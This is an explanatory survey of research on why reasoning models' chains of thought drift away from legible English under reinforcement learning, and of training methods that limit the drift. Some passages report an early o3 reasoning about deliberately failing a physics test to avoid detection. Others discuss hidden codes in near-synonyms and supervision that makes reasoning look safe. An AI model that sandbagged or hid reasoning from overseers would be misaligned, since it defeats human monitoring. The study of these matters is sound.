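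A model can also pick up language mixing by imitating another model's text. Wang and colleagues studied three models distilled from R1. These had learned from R1's text through SFT, with no reward of their own. The study measured mixing by entropy, which is zero when all the text is in one language and rises as the text is spread more evenly over several. Average entropy was higher in all three distilled models than in the models they were built on, and in the largest it rose from 0.07 to 0.23.

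RLVR can also push a model towards a single language. According to earlier work cited in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), GRPO tends to return a model's reasoning to the language that dominated its training. In one small model, rewarding only accuracy reduced the share of reasoning in the requested language to zero. This makes the reasoning harder for the user to read, but it isn't necessarily drift.

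### When the answer does not depend on the reasoning

Selecting for correct answers can shape a chain of thought only if the text affects the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does on 40 tasks, including geometry, small logic puzzles and operations on grids of numbers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on each task with RLVR and measured two properties of its reasoning.

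The first is causal importance. Let p_k be the probability that the model gives to its final answer after only the first k tokens of its reasoning, and p_T the probability after all T tokens. The score is

(1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k from 1 to T,

where JS is a symmetrical relative of KL divergence. If our bot is already almost certain of "7" before it has written any reasoning, p_k hardly changes and the score is close to zero. The second property, sufficiency, is how often a stronger model gives the same answer from the reasoning alone as it does when it also sees the question.

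Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, which means the model's answer was largely fixed before it started to reason. Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer without reasoning. On the tasks where both scores had ended low, this worked about as well as training with reasoning. Where at least one score was high, training with reasoning gave an accuracy 18 percentage points higher.

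The reasoning in the low-scoring cases was vague but not garbled. On a task that involves rotating, mirroring and cropping a grid of numbers, the model came to write general plans or restate the instructions without working out any intermediate grids. Low sufficiency is therefore not the same as drift. The result is still relevant because it shows that on a large class of tasks the reward barely constrains the reasoning, so chance and accidental associations can change it.

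It also complicates the idea that models drift more when they have more to learn. Both scores reliably increased on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points, while sufficiency often fell on tasks with smaller gains. Large gains therefore don't have to make the reasoning harder to follow, though we can't tell how many of them came from new abilities and how many from drawing out existing ones. Tasks with clear reasoning before training also tended to have clear reasoning afterwards, with a correlation of 0.62 for sufficiency.

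In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark, and the model's text broke down completely. A correct choice earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 3. The response could also gain or lose half a point for each of two formatting requirements. One of these was to mark the reasoning with a tag, but the score did not depend on what was inside it.

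When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly, the model's reasoning became incoherent partway through training. The model then stopped writing any reasoning but still earned the format reward. The researchers added a penalty for responses shorter than 600 characters and strengthened the KL penalty, though it was still very small. After that, the model repeated three or four sentences before giving its prediction. It still learned the task, choosing correctly on 72.7% of pairs, up from 25.3% before training. A pair counted as correct only if the model made the right choice with the ideas in both orders.

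The task probably needed little written reasoning, since SFT on the correct choices alone reached 77.1%. The incoherent text may have disappeared because it could only have distracted the model. Mule and colleagues describe these changes from reading the responses but do not report how common they were at each stage, so we can't tell how quickly the reasoning broke down.

A short round of SFT on written explanations before the same reinforcement learning prevented the collapse, and the model gave coherent reasons for its choices. But when Mule and colleagues followed that SFT with another variant of GRPO, the explanations became shorter and were often superficial. For example, the model would prefer an idea because it was "more recent", even though the descriptions contained no dates. Both versions were right 71.35% of the time, so the coherent explanations earned no more reward than the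 superficial ones.

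## Does the strange text do any work for the model?

In Mule and colleagues' experiment, superficial explanations came with as many correct predictions as coherent ones, so the wording apparently contributed little. This would be more surprising in o3, which uses long chains of thought to solve difficult problems. Words such as "vantage" and "marinade" might help it solve them. If so, we would expect more of this text as training gets stronger, and removing it would make the model worse.

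### Rival explanations

The most discussed possibility is that the strange text is a private code, which reward might favour because it lets a model express more in fewer tokens than English does. If so, 1a3orn (2025) predicts in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, removing the odd words would hurt performance a great deal. The words' frequencies should also follow roughly the same curve as in human languages, where the second most common word appears about half as often as the first. Random typing produces a similar curve, however, so finding one would be weak evidence of a code.

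The text could instead be shorthand that the model learned from people's rough notes, which are part of the text that language models train on. A model under pressure to be brief may fall back on this shorthand. If so, the text should contain human habits, even ones that are no use to a model.

The strange text could also be a useless habit, like the phrase "hat-wise" in our bot's sums. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins while wearing red socks and then wears them to every important game. Removing the habit should do little or no harm to the model's performance. Meta's researchers saw something similar while training a model to write code, according to a passage quoted in a comment on 1a3orn's post. Gibberish usually earned lower rewards and became rarer at first, but it could increase later when some responses that contained it succeeded. This is direct evidence that reward can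 reinforce gibberish, though it doesn't show that the gibberish was useless in those responses.

Another stage of training, such as supervised fine-tuning for safety, might have produced the text as a side effect. If so, the text should appear or become much more common when that stage begins.

Meaningless text can also be useful. A Transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so filler gives it more computation before it answers. 1a3orn suggests that filler might also help a model break out of repetitive reasoning by pushing that reasoning further back in the context. In one transcript, o3 repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, writes "Ok I'm going insane. Let's step back", and then returns to the question. If this explanation is right, the odd words should come in long blocks, and any other filler should work just as well.

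Jose, whose study of illegible reasoning appeared soon afterwards, proposed a mixture of these ideas in a comment on the same post. The odd words may have begun as accidents and later become cues for the model's internal reasoning. If so, removing them would make the model slightly worse.

Two other explanations fit the evidence less well. One is that o3 was hiding its thoughts from overseers. In that case it should use odd words most when it has something to hide, but 1a3orn notes that o3 used "marinade" less in alignment tests (6,943 times its rate in human text) than when answering science questions (8,344 times). The other is that two learned habits conflict on unfamiliar questions and produce nonsense. Training should gradually resolve such conflicts, but the odd vocabulary became much more common as o3's training went on.

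### Taking the illegible text away

The main evidence that the strange text is useful comes from an experiment in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. Jose cut off models' reasoning at a legibility threshold, put the legible part back as if the model had just written it, and had the model answer from that. Accuracy fell by 53%. Jose took this as a sign that the illegible text contributed to the answers, even though it was hard for an overseer to follow.

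However, the cut also shortens the chain of thought. If a chain of thought has 2,000 tokens and the cut comes after 800, the model loses 60% of its working, and we would expect it to do worse even if the lost part had been in clear English. To interpret the 53%, we need to know how much accuracy falls when the same models lose an equal amount of legible reasoning.

Another researcher's follow-up to the experiment suggests that length matters a lot. This researcher gave Alibaba's QwQ complete chains of thought that it had written earlier, sampled several answers from each, and compared their accuracy with the model's usual accuracy on the question. The less legible chains of thought led to more correct answers, but the advantage disappeared after the researcher controlled for length. The legibility scores came from the same GPT-4o judge that Jose had used, so the judge's errors could have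 hidden a real effect.

The model might also do worse when its chain of thought stops early simply because that context is unfamiliar, even if the missing text wasn't useful. During training, it always answered after text in its usual style. In the comment on 1a3orn's post, Jose acknowledges that this effect is hard to separate from real usefulness.

Some of the illegible text also came from the badly configured version of R1. In the discussion of *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, Jose says the evidence that models get some use from illegible reasoning is still interesting. Nostalgebraist suspects that R1's gibberish was no help at all, but calls this a hunch and did not test it.

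Illegible reasoning may be more useful than stopping early but still less useful than legible reasoning of the same length. Jose's removal test addresses only the first comparison. For the second, Jose sampled 100 responses to each of 100 questions and checked whether the more legible ones were more often correct. There was very little correlation overall, though on many individual questions legibility correlated with accuracy, positively on some and negatively on others. If odd wording generally improved reasoning, we would expect the less legible responses to have been correct more often.

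According to Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, Jose also found that paraphrasing the illegible sections sometimes restored some of the lost performance. In those cases, the exact tokens can't have been essential. But a successful paraphrase also suggests that the original had some content, so the result doesn't support the idea that the text was pure noise.

### Shorthand that saves no tokens

A private code should be efficient, and this is easier to check. 1a3orn gave DeepSeek V3.2 puzzles about the order of events named after animals. The model's reasoning began in fairly complete sentences, but later it left out verbs and spaces and used forms of "to be" less often. DeepSeek had trained it with a penalty on length, so the model seemed to be inventing a compressed language.

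The model had also shortened the animals' names, such as "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", but these abbreviations saved no tokens. Software that splits text into tokens usually gives a common word its own token and breaks up unusual combinations of letters. "Dog" and "Fish" take one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" take two each. "Ct" and "Bd" take one token each, the same as "Cat" and "Bird". One passage of the model's shorthand took 92 tokens, but only 89 after 1a3orn restored the full words and changed nothing else.

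People who write by hand save effort by leaving out letters, but the model gains nothing by copying their abbreviations. Imitation therefore explains the abbreviations much better than training that optimised for brevity does.

The occasional Chinese words in the reasoning also look human. Most made sense in context, such as the phrase for "at least", but a few were misspelled. One example was 也不知到 instead of 也不知道 (roughly "don't know either"). The last characters are both pronounced "dào", so a person who types Chinese by sound can easily select the wrong one. A language model doesn't type, so it probably learned the mistake from human writing.

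The token count covers only the abbreviations in one passage. Leaving out verbs can also save tokens, and the length penalty may well have made the terse style more common. The style could have come from human notes and then spread because of the reward. 1a3orn read hundreds of chains of thought from several open models and found human shorthand throughout, but people don't write repetitions like "disclaim disclaim" in their notes. 1a3orn accepts that OpenAI's early reasoning models are strange in a different way.

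Whether a code would be worth inventing is also disputed more generally. 1a3orn points out that people rarely solve a problem by creating a new language. Calculus came with new notation, but mathematicians went on explaining it in ordinary language. Critics reply that people have to keep their language intelligible to others, whereas a reward for correct answers doesn't require a chain of thought to be intelligible. Inventing a language is also hard work for a person, but every training step can slightly change how a model uses its words.

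A code could also consist of ordinary words. A commenter on 1a3orn's typology observes that a model could choose among eight near-synonyms for describing a plan, such as "firm", "robust" or "sound", and convey three bits of information that no reader would notice. 1a3orn answers that these words already differ in meaning, so a model has little reason to give them a second meaning, and cites work in which researchers found it hard to teach models to reason in hidden messages. The tests discussed here remove only the odd words, so they would not detect such a code.

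### What o3 does with its own words

In an informal test, a forum user asked o3 to design a sudoku puzzle and inserted a string of o3's own odd words, including "marinade" and "illusions", into the request. The summary of o3's reasoning didn't mention them. When the user inserted "glitch quantum glitch syntax" instead, o3 commented on the words. The user suggested that o3's favourite words are padding that shifts the model's internal state in some simple way but has no meaning.

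A second user reran the "glitch" prompt, and o3 mentioned only that it was aiming for "a more glitchy feel". "Glitch" is a more natural theme for a puzzle than "disclaim", so the original difference may have had little to do with o3's private vocabulary. The second user also tried near-synonyms such as "renounce" and "visions", and o3 referred briefly to one of them. These are single attempts, and the users saw only summaries of o3's reasoning, which may have left things out. Schoen also objects that o3 handles a user's message and its own reasoning as separate channels, so it could ignore "marinade" in a message and still rely on the word in its reasoning.

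The first user later found evidence against the padding idea. In one of the tests that gave models a reason to underperform, "marinade" appeared 114 times in o3's reasoning, 100 of them in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". If the words were interchangeable padding, one phrase shouldn't dominate like this. A reinforced habit could produce this pattern, and a word that nearly always follows the same three others adds little new information for the model.

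Other odd words clearly have meanings. In one passage, o3 uses "overshadows" to mean "overrides", writing that something "overshadows user instruction" because the developer's instructions rank higher. But GPT-5's reasoning contains rows of dots. A commenter on 1a3orn's post noticed that nearly every block in METR's excerpts had exactly 16 dots, so the number of dots can't be a message, and neither can the eight repetitions of "to me" in Alice's negotiations with Bob. One explanation seems unlikely to cover all of these cases.

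### Where o3's filler came from

Schoen at first blamed o3's degraded text entirely on reinforcement learning for capabilities, but changed this view after seeing how much rarer the long repetitions were before safety training. The odd words already appeared before that training. The discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* includes a passage in which an early version of o3 considers whether to fail a physics test on purpose. It argues that ChatGPT normally scores well, so anyone who wants to detect cunning would look for a low score. Midway through, it writes "But overshadow parted illusions:" and then continues in fairly ordinary English. A reader can skip the odd words and still follow the argument, though that doesn't prove the model could do without them.

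The safety training used deliberative alignment, a method that includes supervised fine-tuning on chains of thought in which a model reasons about its developer's rules. Schoen cautions that the comparison does not show that such fine-tuning must harm legibility, and nobody has explained how it produced the repetition. But the timing suggests that most of the repetition was a side effect of this stage and not something o3 needed to find correct answers. Nostalgebraist reached a similar view from reading the transcripts, one of which repeats a 14-word phrase 14 times. Schoen agrees that the repetitions themselves probably do nothing.

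They disagree about the rest of the odd vocabulary. Schoen thinks it is useful but opaque. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Schoen explains that the same word has several meanings and that researchers have not managed to draw up a stable dictionary.

This doesn't rule out a working code. Kottur and colleagues' bots changed the meaning of a symbol depending on the question and the round, and still identified every object they had trained on. But it makes it hard to test whether the text is a code, because any translation of a passage will be partly a guess. One participant in the discussion of the metagaming results said that o3's reasoning is often compatible with several contradictory explanations of its behaviour.

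### Is drift the default?

Schoen claims that the meanings of words will shift by default when developers reward only results and do nothing to prevent it, not that models will invent an alien language. The evidence includes the changing use of "watchers" during o3's training, DeepSeek's description of R1-Zero, and the gibberish that Meta observed. Schoen also thinks that easy remedies probably exist, and so suspects that models with clean reasoning have had extra training.

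In the podcast interview, Schoen argues that messy reasoning is a better sign than clean reasoning. We would expect a model that had learned to make its thoughts look acceptable to write them well, while messy reasoning suggests that training put little pressure on it to look acceptable. The history of o3 weakens this argument, because its messiest text became common after OpenAI had fine-tuned it on chains of thought.

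Nostalgebraist and 1a3orn both see o3 as an outlier. Nostalgebraist doubts that the pressure to solve problems affects legibility much at current levels of ability, so the text could end up legible or not depending on the starting data and other details of training. If text like o3's were the default, some other company following a simple recipe should have produced it too. 1a3orn thinks better training would make OpenAI's models both more readable and more capable, and regards a word like "watchers" as new jargon, far short of a new language.

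They also disagree about how much evidence there is. 1a3orn counts only two independent sources for really strange text, Jose's paper and the family of models descended from o3, and the hosting problem has weakened the first. Another participant asks for evidence from outside OpenAI and says that even completely illegible reasoning from OpenAI's models wouldn't show what happens by default. Schoen replies that nobody has shown that words keep their meanings when a developer rewards results and does nothing else, either.

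Schoen and nostalgebraist disagree partly about words. If models used a few words with shifted meanings, that would confirm Schoen's claim but leave nostalgebraist's mostly intact, since nostalgebraist mainly denies that most models will become as hard to read as o3. Sullivan and Koller's small models fit both views, because two of them became harder to follow than their fine-tuned counterparts and one did not.

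Claude is the most contested example because its reasoning is readable and Anthropic's statements about its training are complicated. In December, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card clarifying that it had "continued our practice of refraining from training on the model's chain of thought". The practice began only with the 4.5 series, and those models still learned from the reasoning of earlier ones. The forum post *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* adds that Claude's chains of thought are usually much shorter than o3's, so they have less room to go wrong.

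Anthropic has also disclosed accidents, which Redwood Research collects in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. A technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error exposed a much smaller number in Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of its training.

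Schoen concludes that there has never been a Claude model whose reasoning was free of such pressure. Nostalgebraist questions how much the accidents mattered, since a grader that sees the reasoning but has no instructions about it may not reward clear writing. The supervised data from earlier models seems more likely to have influenced style, but the two interpret this differently. Nostalgebraist sees it as evidence that a good starting point is valuable, while Schoen takes it to mean that Claude inherited the results of training on reasoning text.

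Training can change a model's reasoning even when the developer scores only the final output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways this happens. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. And if safe-looking reasoning tends to lead to safe-looking answers, rewarding the answers also reinforces the reasoning. Clean reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a developer trained the reasoning directly, and equally weak evidence that it would stay clean without any intervention.

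### Swapping the text instead of cutting it

A better experiment than Jose's would replace the odd text with other text of the same length. Suppose our bargaining bot writes "Two hats make 6, marinade vantage hat-wise, the ball adds 1". Researchers could replace "marinade vantage hat-wise" with odd words that the bot wrote while solving a different problem. This would keep the style and length but remove any information the original words carried about this problem. Researchers could also try a plain-English translation, padded to the same length, and neutral filler such as a row of dots. After each replacement, the bot would continue from that point.

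| Explanation | Odd text from another problem | Plain-English translation | Neutral filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | Accuracy falls | Holds if the translation is complete | Falls |
| Shorthand from human notes | Falls | Holds | Falls |
| Useless habit, or side effect of another stage | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Extra computation, or a way out of a rut | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Learned cue for internal reasoning | Holds | Falls slightly | Falls slightly |

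Further checks would distinguish between explanations that this table does not separate. Deleting the text should hurt performance if the model needs the extra computation, but not if the text is a useless habit. The base model should assign fairly high probability to shorthand from human notes and very low probability to a new code. Comparing versions of the model saved after each stage of training would show whether the text came from the reward for correct answers or from a later stage.

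The model might still do worse just because the replacement is unfamiliar. To check this, researchers could repeat the experiment after briefly training the model on chains of thought with the same kind of replacement. If accuracy recovered almost at once, unfamiliarity would be the likely reason for the drop, though the model might also have learned another way to do what the strange text had helped it do.

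Only OpenAI and the evaluators it works with could run this experiment on o3, because nobody else has its full reasoning and saved versions. Schoen's team looked for the same vocabulary in GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights anyone can download, and did not find it.

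## Which training methods keep a model close to natural language?

Developers can try to limit strange text without knowing whether it is useful. They can change the reward, the starting model, the tasks or the texts the model learns from. The most common method, the KL penalty, is less effective when the strange text earns reward.

### A price on unusual text

The idea of penalising a network for moving away from its original version came from control theory, and an early use was in music. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network on melodies from 30,000 songs. It wrote dull tunes, and 63.3% of its notes belonged to passages that repeated one note too often. They then rewarded it for following rules of composition, such as staying in key, and penalised it for moving away from a frozen copy of the original network. The excessive repetition almost disappeared,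 and listeners preferred the new melodies. A network trained on the rules alone lost most of what it had learned from real songs. By the end of training, the original network gave its notes a typical probability of 0.026, the same as guessing among the 38 options.

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied the penalty to chatbots in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). They rewarded the bot for asking questions and for signs that the user was enjoying the conversation, such as cheerful or long replies. Without the penalty, the bot asked a question every turn and used all 30 tokens it was allowed, producing phrases such as "where did you say to me?". People rated its fluency at 2.36 out of 7, compared with 3.24 for the same learning method with the penalty and 3.73 for a variant.

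The bots trained with the penalty wrote realistic sentences in a polite, cheerful tone. They drew more positive reactions from users than the model had before reward training, but people did not rate the conversations as better. The bots learned from a fixed set of recorded exchanges, so they couldn't try out a strange message and find that it failed. The penalty may therefore have mattered more here than it would in ordinary policy gradient training.

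With the penalty, the model maximises

J(π) = E[R(y)] − β D(π‖π₀),

where π₀ is the frozen starting model and β sets the price of moving away from it. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), programs usually add the reward at the end of a response but spread the penalty over its tokens. The deduction at token t is roughly

β × [log π(yₜ) − log π₀(yₜ)],

with both probabilities taken given the preceding text. Suppose our bot writes "marinade" with probability 0.2 at a point where the starting model gave it 0.0001. The difference in logarithms is 7.6, so with β = 0.1 the word costs 0.76, most of the single point that a correct answer earns. With β = 0.001 it costs less than 0.01. Unlike the task reward, which is one number for the whole text, this deduction falls on the odd word itself.

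Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, extended the penalty to training on human judgements, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They used it to keep the output varied and to keep the text within the range where the reward model is reliable. In some tasks, they also needed it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because they asked people to judge only the style.

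### What the penalty permits

The model that maximises the penalised objective gives each text the probability

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that π* is the only optimum by rewriting the objective as

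J(π) = β log Z − β D(π‖π*).

Training can't change Z, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*.

Suppose a fluent text has a starting probability of 0.001 and a reward of 0.8, while an odd text has a starting probability of 0.000000001 and a reward of 1.0. The odd text starts out a million times less likely. At the optimum, its reward multiplies its relative probability by exp(0.2/β):

- With β = 0.1 the factor is about 7.4, and the odd text ends up about 0.000007 times as likely as the fluent one.
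- With β = 0.01 the factor is about 485 million, and the odd text ends up about 485 times as likely.

Training favours the odd text when β is below about 0.0145. In general, it does so when the odd text's extra reward exceeds β times the logarithm of how many times less probable that text was at the start.

If both texts earn the same reward, the exponential factors cancel and the odd text stays a million times less likely at any β above zero. At the optimum, the penalty would therefore undo chance drift that doesn't raise the reward. It would only discourage wording that helps the model succeed or fools a scorer, and a large enough gain in reward would outweigh the penalty.

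This looks ideal for RLVR, where every correct answer earns the same reward. Dymetman shows that as β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the starting model with its incorrect answers removed and its correct ones kept in their original proportions. Shenfeld and colleagues identified this same model as the nearest one to the starting model that always answers correctly.

But real networks can't set the probability of each text separately. Suppose our bot, which uses the phrase "hat-wise" half the time, is right 55% of the time with it and 45% without. The starting model with its failures removed would use the phrase 55% of the time. Now suppose training can change only how often the bot uses the phrase, and can't improve its sums in any other way. The best policy then raises the log-odds of the phrase by 0.1/β, so the bot uses it 73% of the time with β = 0.1 and more than 99.99% of the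 time with β = 0.01.

Dymetman argues that weak penalties push real networks towards a few successful outputs for the same reason. In a small example with three right answers and two wrong ones, one candidate model is right 93% of the time and keeps the right answers close to their original proportions. Another is right 98% of the time but gives one answer 88% of the probability. Once the penalty weight, β, falls below about 0.06, the second model scores better on the objective. The example shows how this could happen, but not how often it does in large models.

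The formula for the optimum also doesn't show how long training takes to reach it. If chance has moved "hat-wise" from 50% to 73%, a penalty with β = 0.001 pulls its log-odds back by about 0.0002 per batch of four, while chance moves them by about 0.1. A weak penalty would need a very long run to undo even useless drift.

### Grammar, meaning and the frozen model

Whether the penalty protects meaning depends on which model is frozen. A frozen copy of a French-to-English translator takes the French sentence as input, so it gives "dog" a low probability where the French has "child". A penalty based on it protects both grammar and meaning. A general model of English takes only the message as input, so a penalty based on it can't detect a fluent mistranslation. Noukhovitch and colleagues used a general English model in their version of the translation game, with β = 0.05. The penalty recovered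 only 1.2 of the 6.7 points of English BLEU lost to the task reward.

Penalising the writer cannot stop a reader from changing how it interprets the same words. In Lazaridou and colleagues' picture game, people still understood the penalised writer less well than the original captioning model. The penalty also preserves the starting model's faults. If that model already mixed languages or wrote in fragments, moving towards clear prose would lower the reward.

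The penalty weight β is hard to set in advance. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the starting model. For some experiments they therefore chose a target distance and had the program adjust β during training, raising it when the model was too far away and lowering it when it was too close. Each adjustment was at most 2%. Allowing a greater distance gave higher rewards and less natural text.

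*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. It cites a finding that, at a given distance, a penalty raised the reward model's score without raising the true quality of the output. The finding concerns learned rewards, where much of the damage comes from the reward model's mistakes.

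### Why reasoning recipes dropped the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), an open training system for reasoning models, left out the KL penalty. It explains that training on human preferences aims to adjust a model without moving it far from its starting point, whereas a model learning to reason at length may have to move a long way. Dymetman notes that other recent work makes the same argument and calls the penalty too conservative for long chains of thought.

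The formula for the optimum shows what the penalty could cost. If the starting model solves a problem with probability A, the optimal model solves it with probability

A e^(1/β) / (A e^(1/β) + 1 − A).

With β = 0.1, a model can reach almost perfect success on a problem that the starting model solves 30% of the time, but only about 2% on one that it solves once in a million attempts. Length makes this worse if the program sums the penalty over the whole text. A 5,000-token chain of thought with an average divergence of just 0.01 per token has a total divergence of 50, so at β = 0.1 the penalty is five times the reward for a correct answer.

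Some older reasons for the penalty are also weaker in RLVR. The scorer is a program that checks the answer, not a learned model that can be exploited through wording, so there is less need to keep the text within the range where the scorer is reliable. But *DAPO*'s argument is about letting the model learn more freely, and it does not show that the wording will stay natural. Without the penalty, the objective scores a correct solution the same whether it is written in English or gibberish.

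Two things still restrain a model's drift when there is no KL penalty. The model learns from its own samples, which begin as ordinary text, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that this keeps it closer to its starting point than supervised fine-tuning would. Clipping also slows each update, but it does not limit the total change, because each round of sampling starts from the current model. A token whose probability grew by 20% in each of 100 rounds would become about 83 million times as probable. A KL penalty restrains the total change because it always compares the model with the same frozen copy. Without this penalty, how far a model drifts therefore depends heavily on its starting text and the length of the run.

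Dropping the penalty doesn't always work. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes models trained to answer questions about space in video. Their training collapsed easily without the penalty, but a β of only 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. At the optimum, such a small penalty would put almost no limit on drift that raises the reward, so it probably helped by making training steadier. The paper suggests that its type of problem may be unusual.

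### Learning again from a less drifted copy

Seeded iterated learning leaves the reward alone and changes who learns from whom. Lu and colleagues took the idea from research on how languages evolve as each generation learns from the last. A learner who hears only a limited number of examples tends to pick up the regular patterns and lose the exceptions. In the translation game, the method works as follows:

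1. Copy both models. The copies become the teachers, and the originals are the students.
2. Train the teachers together on the German translations for a set number of steps. Their English begins to drift.
3. Have the first teacher translate French captions into English, always choosing its most probable next token.
4. Train the first student to imitate these translations, but only briefly.
5. Train the second student to translate the first student's English into German, then start again from step 1.

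The reward affects the first student only through the teacher's most probable translations, so the student is unlikely to pick up an oddity that the teacher produces only occasionally. The method needs no human text after the initial training.

Before the game, the models scored 29.4 for English and 15.7 for German. Ordinary training on the task raised German by 11.3 points but lowered English by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised German by 12.6 points and kept English at its original level. The comparison method continued to imitate human translations during the game, much like the interleaved supervised updates in the bargaining experiments. Its English still drifted when imitation had a low weight, and the higher weights that preserved its English left its German 0.9 to 3.6 points below that of seeded iterated learning.

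The method helped grammar more than meaning. The messages became 11% more predictable to a separate model of English, measured by negative log-likelihood, but an image model's success at using them to pick the right photograph out of 20 did not change. We might expect this, because a student can filter out irregular grammar but would copy a consistent error, such as a teacher always writing "punk" for "child". Training each teacher only briefly before the student takes over probably protects meaning.

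Two further tests support this account of the method. In a simpler game, Lu and colleagues had the student imitate all of the teacher's probabilities instead of just its most probable messages. The longer the student imitated, the worse its language got, presumably because it picked up more of the teacher's oddities. In the translation game, they stopped using the method partway through and continued with ordinary training. English scores immediately began to fall sharply while German scores kept improving, so the earlier rounds had given no lasting protection.

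Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, combined the two approaches. The teacher's loss is now

L(teacher) = L(task) + α L(human text),

where α is the weight on imitating human translations, while the student still only imitates the teacher. They had found a weakness in each method on its own. Models that mixed the task and human text directly kept good English for about 150,000 steps and then suddenly lost it, and a larger α only delayed the collapse. Models from seeded iterated learning avoided the collapse but gave low probabilities to real human translations.

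The collapse came when the two parts of the mixed loss began to push the first model's parameters in opposite directions. The human text came from talks and the task used photo captions, which may explain the conflict. The combined method avoided both the conflict and the collapse, and finished with the highest English BLEU of the methods tested. It gave human translations a higher probability than seeded iterated learning did, but a lower one than the mixed loss did. Adding human translations directly to the student's training data was much less stable.

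These gains may depend on the set-up. Both studies used small recurrent networks and passed an approximate gradient from the German back through the English, instead of using a policy gradient. When Noukhovitch and colleagues tried seeded iterated learning with Transformers and REINFORCE, it did worse than ordinary training on both languages, even after they tuned it extensively and corresponded with the original researchers.

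### Elastic Reset

Noukhovitch and colleagues' own method, Elastic Reset, moves the model's weights back from time to time. Alongside the model's weights θ, the program keeps a running average, which it updates after each training step:

average ← 0.99 × average + 0.01 × θ.

After a set number of steps, the averaged weights replace the model's current weights, and the average is reset to the starting model's weights. Training then continues. The researchers also used a very small KL penalty (β = 0.001).

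| Training in the translation game | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| First model frozen | 36.3 | 30.8 |
| Task reward only | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| With KL penalty | 30.8 | 33.2 |
| With continued imitation of human translations | 35.2 | 32.2 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 27.3 | 28.2 |
| Elastic Reset | 36.3 | 32.9 |

Elastic Reset kept English at the level of the frozen model and scored only 0.3 points lower on German than training on the task reward alone. The timing of the final measurement helped, because the 50,000-step run had a reset every 23,000 steps and the scores in the table come from 4,000 steps after the last one. But Elastic Reset still did better when Noukhovitch and colleagues compared the best English at each level of German over the whole run.

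It is less clear why the method works. The researchers describe the average as lying between the current model and the starting model, but with their settings the starting model's share falls below one in a million after about 1,400 steps. By the first reset, the average should consist almost entirely of recent weights. The recovery may therefore come more from averaging out noise in recent updates than from returning to the original model.

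Elastic Reset had a small advantage on a larger task, where GPT-2 completed film reviews and earned reward for positive sentiment. Elastic Reset reached a sentiment score of 0.611, compared with 0.596 for a standard algorithm with a KL penalty, and the perplexity of human reviews was 33.3 instead of 33.5. Both differences are within the reported uncertainty. English BLEU is sensitive to both wording and meaning, so the translation results suggest that Elastic Reset gives some protection to each, but Noukhovitch and colleagues did not measure the two separately in the translation task.

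### Giving the same words several uses

Jacob and colleagues tried to protect meaning by training on several tasks at once. Their game has two shapes and two buttons, and they added a second version with the reward reversed, so that the correct button is blue for a triangle and red for a square. Each version has its own speaker, but both speakers send messages to the same listener.

Suppose both speakers begin by sending "push red" for a triangle with probability 0.2, and the listener presses the button the message names with probability 0.6. With only the original game, this start leads to swapped meanings. With both games, the first speaker's habit pushes the listener away from English, but the same habit is correct English in the second game and pushes the listener back equally. The listener therefore stays at 0.6 at first, while each speaker learns to send the messages that work best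 with this listener, which are the English ones. After that, all three move towards English. Jacob and colleagues prove that the listener never swaps the meanings if it starts above 0.5 and the speakers start out the same.

In the strategy game, one model learned to carry out instructions under three sets of rules, each with its own instruction-giver and different strengths for each type of soldier. With its training partner, this model won 76.5% of games under the original rules, compared with 65.7% for a model trained only on those rules. With an instruction-giver that had only been trained to imitate people, it won 60.7%, compared with 48.4% for the other model. It also built the wrong kind of soldier about a third less often.

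Part of this advantage came from extra practice, because the model played the same number of games under each of the three sets of rules, which tripled its total. A model that played that total under the original rules alone won 86.9% of games with its partner and 59.2% with the imitation-trained instruction-giver. The model trained on three sets of rules was only 1.5 points better with the imitation-trained instruction-giver, but its win rate fell much less when its partner changed, which suggests that less of its success depended on private meanings.

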